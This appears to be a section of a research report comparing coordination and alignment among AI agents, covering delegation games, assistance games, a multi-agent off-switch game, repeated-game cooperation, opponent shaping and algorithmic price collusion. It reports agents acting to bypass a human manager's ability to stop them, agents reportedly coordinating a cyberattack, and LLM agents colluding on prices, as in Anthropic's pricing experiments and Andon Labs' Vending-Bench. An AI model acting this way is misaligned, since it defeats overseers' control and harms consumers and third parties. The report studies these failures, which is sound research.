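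When payoffs stand for preferences, a payoff table shows how far the players agree about the outcomes of one game. The same two agents may agree in Hi-Lo and disagree over a hotel, so a score for the agents themselves would have to cover the range of situations they are likely to meet. How they act in those situations is a separate question. Kosoy's measure works well for checking whether one agent's action served another, but using it to define alignment would count every failure to coordinate in Hi-Lo as a conflict of preferences. It would also make coordination part of alignment by definition, before anyone had examined whether the two can vary separately.

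## Whether coordination is a special case of alignment

Writers answer this question differently mainly because they mean different things by alignment. If alignment means that a group's behaviour serves some objective, then coordinating well is part of being aligned. If it means that agents' preferences agree, then agents can be aligned and still fail to coordinate, or coordinate without being aligned. Some researchers reverse the relationship and treat alignment between a person and a machine as a coordination problem.

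### What each answer assumes

Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, use "alignment" in the behavioural sense when they say agents must align to complete their assigned tasks. They call this "objective alignment" and list it beside alignment with human values and with users' preferences. Kosoy's measure is similar in that it counts a failure to coordinate as misalignment.

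Treating coordination as a special case of alignment can't be refuted if it is a matter of definition, but it makes it harder to tell how to fix a failure. Suppose two friends planning a trip together each use a travel assistant. If the assistants want different trips, the friends have to find a compromise. If the assistants want the same trip but book different weeks, one message between them would solve the problem. The definition calls both cases misalignment. It also depends on whose objective counts. When petrol stations coordinate to keep prices high, they are aligned with their owners' interests and misaligned with drivers' interests.

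The reversed view comes from work on assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the best-known version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in 2016. In CIRL, a person and a robot act in the same setting and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. The robot has to learn this from what the person does, and the person can choose actions that make it easier to learn.

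Suppose a friend wants either comfort or a low price, and the assistant doesn't know which. The friend books the first night of a ten-night trip, and the assistant books the other nine. Each night that suits the friend is worth 1 to both of them.

| | Assistant books more of the same | Assistant books the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Friend books what they like | 10 | 1 |
| Friend books what they dislike | 0 | 9 |

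There are two equilibria, worth 10 and 9. The better one is much more natural, but the payoff table has the same structure as in the example of the sexton's lanterns. The first booking is a signal that both parties must interpret the same way, so finding out what a person wants is a coordination problem.

The example works because the assistant already shares its friend's payoff. Assistance games assume a shared payoff, while much alignment work tries to give real systems one. The reversed view therefore covers only the part of alignment in which a machine that already shares someone's payoff has to learn how to serve that person.

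Even that part rests on further assumptions. Assistance games are attractive partly because they can make a machine corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines three assumptions behind this result: the game happens only once, the person is rational, and giving feedback places no burden on them. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce a machine that resists correction.

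### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues argue formally for separating preferences from the ability to act on them. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one agent. The game is a tuple (S, u, û), where S is the set of combinations of strategies the agents can choose, u gives each agent's payoff for every outcome, and û gives each principal's payoff.

Their running example has two self-driving cars that can each take the motorway or a beachfront road. Sharing a road causes congestion.

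| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get 5 between them, half of the 10 they would get if the first car took the beachfront. This is partly because the first car prefers the motorway while its passenger would rather see the sea. The cars also get in each other's way, and their own total is 6 when it could be 8.

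Four measures separate these faults:

| Measure | What it compares | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | An agent's payoffs and its principal's | Agent and principal have identical preferences |
| Individual capability (IC) | What an agent gets and what it could have got, given the others' strategies | The agent plays a best response |
| Collective alignment (CA) | Each agent's payoffs and the agents' total welfare | All the agents have identical preferences |
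| Collective capability (CC) | The welfare the agents reach, their worst equilibrium and their best outcome | The agents reach the best outcome |

Individual alignment is what this report calls agent-principal alignment, and collective alignment is agent-agent alignment. To calculate either, Sourbut and colleagues first rescale the payoffs so that adding a constant or changing the units makes no difference. They then measure the distance between the rescaled payoffs. In the version they use for their experiments, this gives

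IA = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the agent's payoffs and the principal's across all outcomes. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.

Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about total welfare, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. For two agents whose payoffs vary equally, the same formula applies, with ρ as the correlation between the agents. Collective alignment is then 1 in Hi-Lo, about 0.57 in Battle of the Sexes, 0.2 in the Stag Hunt, 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 in Matching Pennies.

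Turner had objected to correlation because it counts outcomes that no sensible player would reach. Sourbut and colleagues include those outcomes on purpose. The agents' capabilities affect which outcomes are likely, so leaving some out would mix capability into the measure of alignment.

Individual capability is the fraction

(what the agent gets − the worst it could get) / (the best it could get − the worst it could get),

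with the other agents' strategies held fixed. It resembles Kosoy's fraction, but it measures what a player does for itself.

Collective capability measures how far the agents improve on selfish play. For agents that always play best responses, it is 0 if they can guarantee only the total welfare of their worst equilibrium and 1 if they can guarantee that of the best outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, total welfare is 2 in the worst equilibrium and 4 in the best outcome, so agents that can guarantee at least 3 score 0.5. The score does not depend on whether the agents improve through communication, commitments, norms or institutions.

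Sourbut and colleagues considered a different approach, which treats agents that can make binding promises as playing another game. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, they note, the only thing to do is defect, and agents that were better at cooperating would never have faced one. They rejected this approach because it would mix the agents' preferences with their ability to cooperate.

The line between individual and collective capability is less convincing. If two Hi-Lo players guess differently, each gets 0 and could have got more by matching the other, so both score 0 for individual capability, even though neither made a mistake it could have avoided alone. Most people would call this a failure of the pair rather than of either player.

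### Each measure can change alone

According to Proposition 1, any one of the four measures can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other three stay fixed. In the proof, capability can change without any change to the payoffs because it describes how the agents play. The proof varies agent-principal alignment by changing only the principals' payoffs. It varies agent-agent alignment by changing the agents' payoffs and then adjusting the principals' so that each agent is as close to its principal as before.

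The proposition depends heavily on the definitions, which base alignment on the payoff tables and capability on how the agents play. It shows that the two ideas can be separated without contradiction, which is enough to answer the question if alignment means agreement in preferences. It doesn't show that they vary separately in practice. Training that makes agents better at working together may also change what they want.

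### Perfect control with almost nothing to show for it

When two perfectly aligned agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma for their principals, the principals lost half of the possible welfare. Lemma 2 shows that the loss can be almost total. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.99, mutual defection gives each 0.01, a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent has exactly the same preferences as its principal and always plays a best response, so individual alignment and individual capability are both 1. Both agents still defect, and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99, a loss of 98% of the range between the worst and best payoffs. Other Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100%.

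The two agents in that game have quite different preferences, with a collective alignment of only about 0.29. Bringing agents' preferences closer together may not solve the problem, as Lemma 4 shows using the Traveler's Dilemma, a game that the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994.

An airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases. It asks each traveller separately to claim a whole-number value from 2 to 100, and pays both the lower claim. If the claims differ, it adds 2 to the payment of the traveller who claimed less and deducts 2 from the other's. If both claim 100, each gets 100. But a traveller who expects the other to claim 100 does better by claiming 99, which pays 99 + 2 = 101. If the other expects that claim of 99, they should claim 98, which pays 98 + 2 = 100, because also claiming 99 would pay only 99.

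The same reasoning applies to every pair of equal claims above 2, because undercutting by 1 always gains 1. If the claims differ, the higher claimant does better by matching the lower one. The only equilibrium is therefore (2, 2), where each traveller gets 2 and neither can claim less.

The travellers' interests barely conflict, because both want the lower claim to be as high as possible and disagree only about who gets the bonus. Across all 9,801 outcomes, their payoffs correlate at about 0.99, which makes their collective alignment about 0.92. If their agents share these preferences exactly and always play best responses, the principals still lose 98 each on a payoff scale of 0 to 101. As the number of possible claims grows and the bonus stays the same, collective alignment and the share of welfare lost both approach 1.

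The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a version closer to AI in his slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*. Two agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The worse part determines the overall quality, which both agents care about most, but each slightly prefers to provide the lower-quality part. Each would get a payoff of 111 if both chose 100, but in equilibrium both choose 0 and get 11.

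These results depend heavily on perfect rationality. A traveller who claims 100 against another claim of 100 gets 100. The best reply would have paid 101 and the worst 4, so the traveller's individual capability is 96/97, or about 0.99. Two agents this close to perfect rationality could therefore receive 100 each. Conitzer asks whether some human cognitive limitations prevent such tragedies, and whether designers should copy those limitations. Copying them might work in this game, but Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some other games small individual errors can reduce welfare almost to its minimum.

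### How much the principals can lose

Theorem 1 combines the measures into an upper limit on what the principals lose. Here welfare means the average payoff, a hat marks the principals, and n is the number of principals:

ŵ_best − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(w₀ − w_ε) + r(1 − CC)(w_best − w₀) + R.

- **ŵ_best − ŵ** is the principals' loss, the gap between the best welfare they could have had and what they get.
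- **(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ)** covers agents that want something different from their principals. A mismatch counts for more when the principal has strong preferences, which m̂ᵢ measures. K is a constant that turns distances between preferences into differences in payoff.
- **r(w₀ − w_ε)** covers individual mistakes. It compares the agents' worst equilibrium, w₀, with the worst outcome that could arise when agents play imperfect responses, w_ε. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.
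- **r(1 − CC)(w_best − w₀)** is the part of the gap between the agents' worst equilibrium and their best outcome that they fail to close together.
- **R** covers cases where the agents give the principals the wrong relative weights. It can be zero if every agent's payoffs have the same scale relative to its principal's, or if the agents all have identical preferences.

The last term is easy to overlook. Suppose one friend values hotel A at 3 and hotel B at 1, while the other values them at 1 and 2. Hotel A is better in total, by 4 to 3. If the second friend's assistant has payoffs ten times as large as its friend's, it still ranks the hotels as its friend does, but two assistants that maximise the sum of their own payoffs will choose B, by 21 to 13. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect agent-principal alignment and perfect capability guarantee only an outcome on the principals' Pareto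 frontier. Reaching the highest welfare also requires agreement about how much each principal's wishes count.

Collective alignment enters the formula only through R, but it also limits the welfare the principals can achieve. A separate result shows that, as the players' preferences become more alike, the best achievable welfare approaches the total they would get if everyone could have their favourite outcome. The Coordination-Alignment inequalities attribute the gap between the two to misalignment.

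Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random delegation games. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games with about ten outcomes each for each value of the fourth. The principals' average welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limit became looser. Randomly generated payoffs may differ greatly from those of real tasks, so the relative importance of the measures could easily be different elsewhere.

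They also estimated the measures from a sample of outcomes in 100 random games of various sizes, and found alignment far easier to infer than capability. An observer can compare preferences using whatever outcomes occur, but judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved. It also requires seeing the agents act both alone and together, because performance in one setting is a poor predictor of performance in the other.

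The comparison assumes that the observer can see the payoffs of both agents and principals. In a real system, the observer mostly sees behaviour and has to guess at the preferences behind it, so alignment may be much harder to infer outside the simulation.

### Good coordination, wrong purpose

The two lemmas show that alignment does not guarantee good results. Agents can also coordinate successfully without being aligned with their principals, who may then be worse off than if the agents had coordinated badly. For example, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how a group of OpenAI's agents secretly coordinated a cyberattack on another company in 2026.

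In delegation-game terms, such agents have high collective capability and low individual alignment. Theorem 1 only bounds the principals' losses, but it suggests why better teamwork among the agents may not help the principals. Higher collective capability brings the agents closer to their own best outcome, which may be poor for the principals.

Anderson concludes more broadly that safety often does not compose, meaning that a group can lack a safety property that each of its members has. A result about corrigibility is a precise example.

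### Agents that would each wait, but not together

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends an earlier model of a single agent that is unsure whether a person would approve of some action. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. Acting is worth u to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is worth the expected value of the larger of u and 0. That is never less than the agent can expect from choosing by itself, so the agent waits.

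A person who makes mistakes weakens the case for waiting. In the model, the person approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more errors. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

An agent defers when it is uncertain enough and trusts the person enough. For example, when σ and β both equal 1, it defers if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

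Now suppose a firm has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β again equal to 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The agents then expect the following payoffs:

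| | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent switches off, each agent prefers to wait, since 0.49 is more than 0.48. Both are therefore corrigible by this test. Yet in the only equilibrium without randomising, both act and bypass the manager. If an agent waits, the manager can choose to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm, so it launches its own campaign first. Both agents would expect to do better if both waited. The first would expect 0.39 instead of −0.10, and the second 0.40 instead of 0.10.

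The agents and the manager in this example have the same preferences, since they all receive the firm's actual earnings. The agents disagree only about which campaign will do well, but this is enough to create something like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Perfect alignment, both between the agents and with their principal, therefore doesn't ensure that the principal keeps control.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of both actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. The manager's decision about one campaign then doesn't affect the other, so each agent faces the same choice as it would alone. Small departures from this sum can make the result fail. For example, an agent might expect its action to be worth 0.4 alone, while the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than their sum. If it thinks the other agent will act, it expects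 its own action to add 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so it stops waiting.

The example has some features that favour the result. Each agent's expected value of 0.48 lies just inside the threshold, and the agents cannot talk or learn from each other. The result also depends on the manager making errors, because waiting would never be worse than acting if the manager always chose the best option left open. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same problem with many other ways of combining the two actions, so it doesn't depend on this particular budget. They leave settings with several principals to later work.

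Agrawal and colleagues also count a group as incorrigible if it has even one bad equilibrium. In an earlier version of the work, they describe two nations' AI systems facing a cyber crisis. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system should wait if it thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to wait, so these systems might well coordinate on waiting.

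*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had earlier studied narrower cases, in which two agents can ask a human for supervision. It worked out what an agent defending against an adversary must believe about the game and the human's rationality to keep asking.

### Would progress on coordination bring progress on alignment?

A Twitter user has claimed that coordination and alignment are distinct problems, but that solving coordination requires solving alignment. On this view, to make full use of many agents, a very capable AI would have to work out which other agents are aligned with it and keep its own subagents aligned. It would therefore have to solve the open problems of alignment.

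The 2026 essay *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* replies that an AI could gain nearly all the benefits of coordination without solving those problems, which it takes to be shaping what a new mind ends up wanting and overseeing a mind more capable than one's own. An AI that delegates to copies of itself faces neither problem. The copies may still behave differently because they have different instructions and information, but the AI in charge is at least as capable as they are and can supervise them.

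Independent AIs can't rely on being copies of each other to coordinate, but people with conflicting goals already coordinate through reputations and legal systems, without a deep theory of human values. AIs might have further tools, such as cryptographic proof of what code an agent is running, deposits that an agent loses if it breaks an agreement, or complete logs of its actions.

The essay allows one exception, an AI that builds a successor more capable than itself. Such an AI would face the same problem people face now, but it would have a reason to solve it only if it had stable goals and wanted its successor to share them. An AI that only follows instructions could build a successor without caring what the successor wants. The essay suggests that training for coordination favours AIs of this kind, but calls this view highly uncertain.

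The argument seems right about what coordination requires. The Traveler's Dilemma supports it, because a binding agreement to claim 100 would leave both travellers better off without changing what either wants. The assumption that most of the benefit comes from working with copies and equals is weaker. If an AI often has to rely on more capable specialists, it will need a way to oversee them, and the original claim becomes more plausible. The essay accepts that coordination creates demand for tools close to alignment research, some of which may help.

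### Calls to look beyond the single agent

Some researchers go further and argue that aligning agents one at a time is the wrong approach. Carichon and colleagues give the example of an earthquake after which agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid together. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government favours its own citizens and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could agree on the task, satisfy their own users and still distribute the aid unfairly.

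Carichon and colleagues propose "holistic alignment", in which agents' objectives are compatible enough for them to complete the task without sacrificing human wellbeing or the variety of users' values and preferences. They also want alignment to be treated as a continuing process, because agents change as they interact. The example is a good argument for testing groups as well as individuals, but the definition is less helpful because a group can fail it in several unrelated ways. It may also be impossible to satisfy everyone. In that case they would choose among outcomes on the Pareto frontier, which requires someone to decide whose wishes go unmet.

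In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give cooperation the role usually given to alignment. They define it as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition between individuals. This definition is broader than the one used here. In their opening scenario, rival reservation systems each do their own job perfectly, making phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and people go hungry while tables stand empty.

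They go too far in concluding that, among agents that respond to one another, getting the objective right "stops being what separates success from failure". The reservation systems make phantom bookings because their objectives leave out the harm to everyone else, and systems whose objectives counted this harm would have less reason to make them. Theorem 1 also includes a term for agents with the wrong objectives, and cooperation cannot remove that term. They are right, though, that good objectives may still leave several equilibria, some of them bad.

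One objection that Trivedi and colleagues answer is that a single well-aligned system would be easier to make safe than many agents that might collude or race one another. They reply that even a single system has to operate among people, institutions and other algorithms that react to it. This reply is fair for systems released into markets or public life, but it is weaker for a system that works in isolation on a narrow task.

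Another objection is that competition will produce cooperation by itself, because users and regulators will reject systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues respond that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings between partners who can recognise one another and punish bad behaviour. AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and a developer can retrain an agent or re-release it under another name.

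## Cooperation sustained by repeated play instead of a shared goal

When two agents interact repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other for its earlier actions. Even if each cares only about its own payoff, they may then treat each other as well as teammates would. An observer could easily conclude that they share a goal, but their cooperation lasts only while it benefits each of them.

### When the next round matters enough

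Suppose two players repeat the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that there will be a next round.

One strategy for the repeated game is the grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. If both players follow it, each earns

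2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects instead gets 3 once. The partner then defects forever, so the defector can do no better than 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so cooperation holds if

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the gain from defecting once, and the denominator is the difference between a defector's payoff in the first round and in each later one. Delaying defection doesn't change the comparison, which is the same after a hundred rounds of cooperation as in the first round. The threat is credible because a player whose partner always defects does best by defecting too.

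The players' preferences haven't changed. Their payoffs in each round still have a correlation of −0.8, and each would defect if there were no consequences.

The derivation assumes that each player sees what the other did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a similar condition for two sellers who may fail to notice a rival's price cut. With the payoffs used here, if players notice a defection with probability ρ, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ). The discount factor must then be at least 2/3 if players notice half of all defections, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough if they never notice.

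Language models can reason in much the same way. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model playing a Prisoner's Dilemma that had a 25% chance of ending after each round. Mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection paid 1, and defecting against a cooperator paid 5. The model predicted that its partner would retaliate if it defected and that, with about four rounds left on average, it would lose more from retaliation than it could gain from a single 5. The game's discount factor is 0.75, above the grim-trigger threshold of (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The model's stated reason for keeping its partner's trust was to maximise its own score.

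### Tit-for-tat and the last round

Tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, is more forgiving than the grim trigger. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Defecting forever against tit-for-tat yields no more than it does against the grim trigger. Alternating between defecting and cooperating yields 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which is worth 3/(1 − δ²). That is no more than the 2/(1 − δ) from constant cooperation once δ reaches 1/2, so with these payoffs the threshold is the same as for the grim trigger.

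The two strategies differ after a mistake. If one of two grim-trigger players defects by accident, both end up defecting forever and get 1 a round. After the same mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, because each copies the other's previous move, and they average 1.5 a round.

Neither strategy keeps two fully rational players cooperating if they both know which round is the last. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves this for a game in which one agent can give up something to benefit another. In the last round, there are no later rounds for helping to affect, so the agent keeps what it has. In the round before, the agent knows nobody will help in the last round whatever it does now, so it again has no reason to help. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It also rules out cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whether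 the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand.

### Many equilibria, and agents from different developers

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but it makes many other outcomes possible too. According to the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, patient players can sustain almost any division of the gains. More exactly, take any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce and that gives each player more than it can secure alone. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium yields that pair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so all these arrangements can be equilibria:

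| Arrangement | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| They take turns defecting | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Row defects every fourth round and Column always cooperates | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 |

The players therefore face equilibrium selection again. Suppose Row expects to defect every fourth round, while Column expects both to cooperate in every round, and each punishes any departure from the pattern it expects with the grim trigger. When Row defects in the fourth round, Column treats this as a betrayal and defects from then on. Row treats Column's defection as a betrayal too, and also defects from then on. Each now gets 1 a round, although either arrangement would have given both players at least 1.5.

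In 2020 Jesse Clifton, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that agents deployed by different principals could fail in this way. Clifton treats the choice of which agent to deploy as a move in a game between the principals. To separate alignment problems from coordination problems, he assumes that each agent's goals exactly match its principal's. The principals might agree on a measure of joint welfare, then deploy agents that maximise it and punish any agent that does not. But many combinations of agents could fit that description, and agents from different combinations may do arbitrarily badly together.

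Clifton's example is a lopsided version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. If the players take turns giving way, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5. If the better-off player gives way twelve times for every seven by the other, both average about 0.9. One player can also hurt the other more than the other can hurt it, and might demand better terms for that reason. Two developers could each train their agents to treat a different one of these arrangements as "fair", and each agent would then punish the other for behaviour the other was trained to consider fair.

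Agents can also start from conflicting beliefs. Suppose one agent makes a threat that it may or may not have committed itself to carrying out. If the agent expects the target to take the threat seriously, but the target thinks the agent is probably bluffing, then the agent may commit itself and the target may refuse, which gives both their worst outcome. In Clifton's model, this never happens when both agents start from the same estimate of how likely a commitment is. Clifton therefore suggests that principals agree on how their agents should form such estimates.

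One critic replied that principals who can coordinate so thoroughly might as well deploy a single agent. That is true if they can agree on everything, but Clifton also considers more limited agreements, such as a common bargaining procedure for the highest-stakes encounters. The critic also thought the basic problem was that an agent doesn't know who its partner is. This is the problem of zero-shot coordination, except that these agents also have different goals.

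### Training agents to reciprocate

Agents that learn by trial and error rarely discover tit-for-tat unaided. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that agents which each simply improve their own return in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually learn to defect. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the adjustable numbers that determine two agents' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected discounted return. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ by

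a∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which changing θ₁ raises V₁ fastest, and a is the size of the step. This treats the partner as if it would never change.

Their method, LOLA, takes into account that the partner is learning too. It assumes that the partner's next step will be b∇₂V₂, and improves the first agent's return after that step instead of before it. The update becomes

a∇₁V₁ + ab(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

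In the new term, ∇₂V₁ is the direction in which a change in the partner's policy would most help the first agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how the first agent's policy affects what the partner learns. Together they move the first agent towards policies that lead the partner to learn behaviour that helps the first agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such policy is to cooperate after the partner cooperates and defect after it defects, since the partner then learns that cooperating brings it more reward.

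Pairs of LOLA agents did learn tit-for-tat, and Foerster and colleagues describe them as cooperating "out of self-interest". In repeated Matching Pennies, where agents have nothing to gain from cooperating, the same method led to the Nash equilibrium. Trying to influence a partner's learning in this way is called opponent shaping. LOLA's main weakness is that it assumes the partner is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) notes that this assumption is false when both agents use LOLA, and calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

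A later method has "alignment" in its name. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, start from a standard quantity called the advantage. This is how much better a move is than what the agent could expect on average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage, A₁, with

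A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂,

where A₂ is the partner's current advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. The added term has four cases:

| How play has gone for the agent so far | Current move helps the partner | Current move hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Well | The move becomes more likely | The move becomes less likely |
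| Badly | The move becomes less likely | The move becomes more likely |

For example, suppose β and γ are both 1 and a move loses the agent 1 and gains the partner 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, and the agent learns to make the sacrifice. If they add up to −2, the total is −3, and it learns not to.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents played a strategy very close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a player gets 1 point for picking up any coin but loses 3 whenever the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour. The agents cooperated with each other and with players that always cooperate, and players that always defect could not exploit them.

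The "alignment" in Advantage Alignment is between two learning signals, not between the agents' final goals. The method assumes that each agent maximises its own return, because otherwise one agent couldn't influence another by changing which actions earn a high return. An agent that had adopted its partner's goal would give the partner's advantage, A₂, a fixed positive weight. In Advantage Alignment, the weight depends on how the partner has treated the agent and can turn negative.

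The added term is also zero when the agents are already at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not change the behavior of a pair that has settled into defecting in every round.

Language models seem to need something similar if developers train them in groups. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary multi-agent training drove models towards greedy play in every social dilemma tested, and uses Advantage Alignment to counter this.

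### Prices that rise without an agreement

Most of the evidence that AI agents cooperate for strategic reasons comes from markets, where the cooperation is usually collusion. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Without communicating, the sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), they punished price cuts by lowering their own prices, and the punishments faded over several periods.

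Fish and colleagues then had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest colluding or mention that the rival was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Their prices still settled well above the competitive level. When one agent cut or raised its price, the other tended to do the same for several periods. A later version of the work reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

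They also tested whether fear of retaliation contributed to the high prices. They reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had the first time. This result is better evidence than the plans alone, because a model's written reasoning may not drive its choices.

More recent agents need even less help. In a pricing experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices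 to the penny.

A public board makes every price cut visible, which creates the best conditions for punishing a defector. But the matching prices don't show that the agents were trying to avoid punishment. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice, so each may have just copied the prices it saw.

The same similarity can also destroy cooperation. In an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. This is hard to explain by a shared goal, since agents that cared about total welfare would keep cooperating, at least with the payoffs used here. Agents that only match payoffs might well defect together, for instance if they all expected the game to end soon or all expected the others to defect.

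Collusion has also appeared in a less stylised business simulation. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in the company's Vending-Bench test and later noted that the plan had worked.

### Five ways to tell the difference

The grim-trigger calculation suggests which incentives a researcher could vary to test for a shared goal, as Harth's argument requires:

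| What the researcher changes | Agents that only match payoffs | Agents that share a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the last round | Defect in it, and perhaps earlier | Keep cooperating |
| Lower the discount factor | Stop cooperating below the threshold | Keep cooperating |
| Hide past actions | Defect more, since the partner can't respond | Keep cooperating, unless they need the information to coordinate |
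| Replace the partner | Stop if the new partner can't reward or punish them | Keep cooperating if the new partner has the same goal |
| Allow unobserved help or harm | Don't help at their own expense, and do harm if it pays | Help, and avoid harm |

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, explain what tests like these can establish. An agent that gives something up to help a partner may expect repayment, so the sacrifice alone doesn't show concern for the partner. To test for this motive, a researcher can change only whether the partner will learn of the choice. If the agent helps less when the partner won't find out, it was helping at least partly for what it would get back. This conclusion assumes that the change affects nothing else, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several tests that rest on different assumptions.

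*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, partly in Prisoner's Dilemmas that the models knew would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Payoff-matching predicts almost exactly this pattern. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always at first and still did so 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people.

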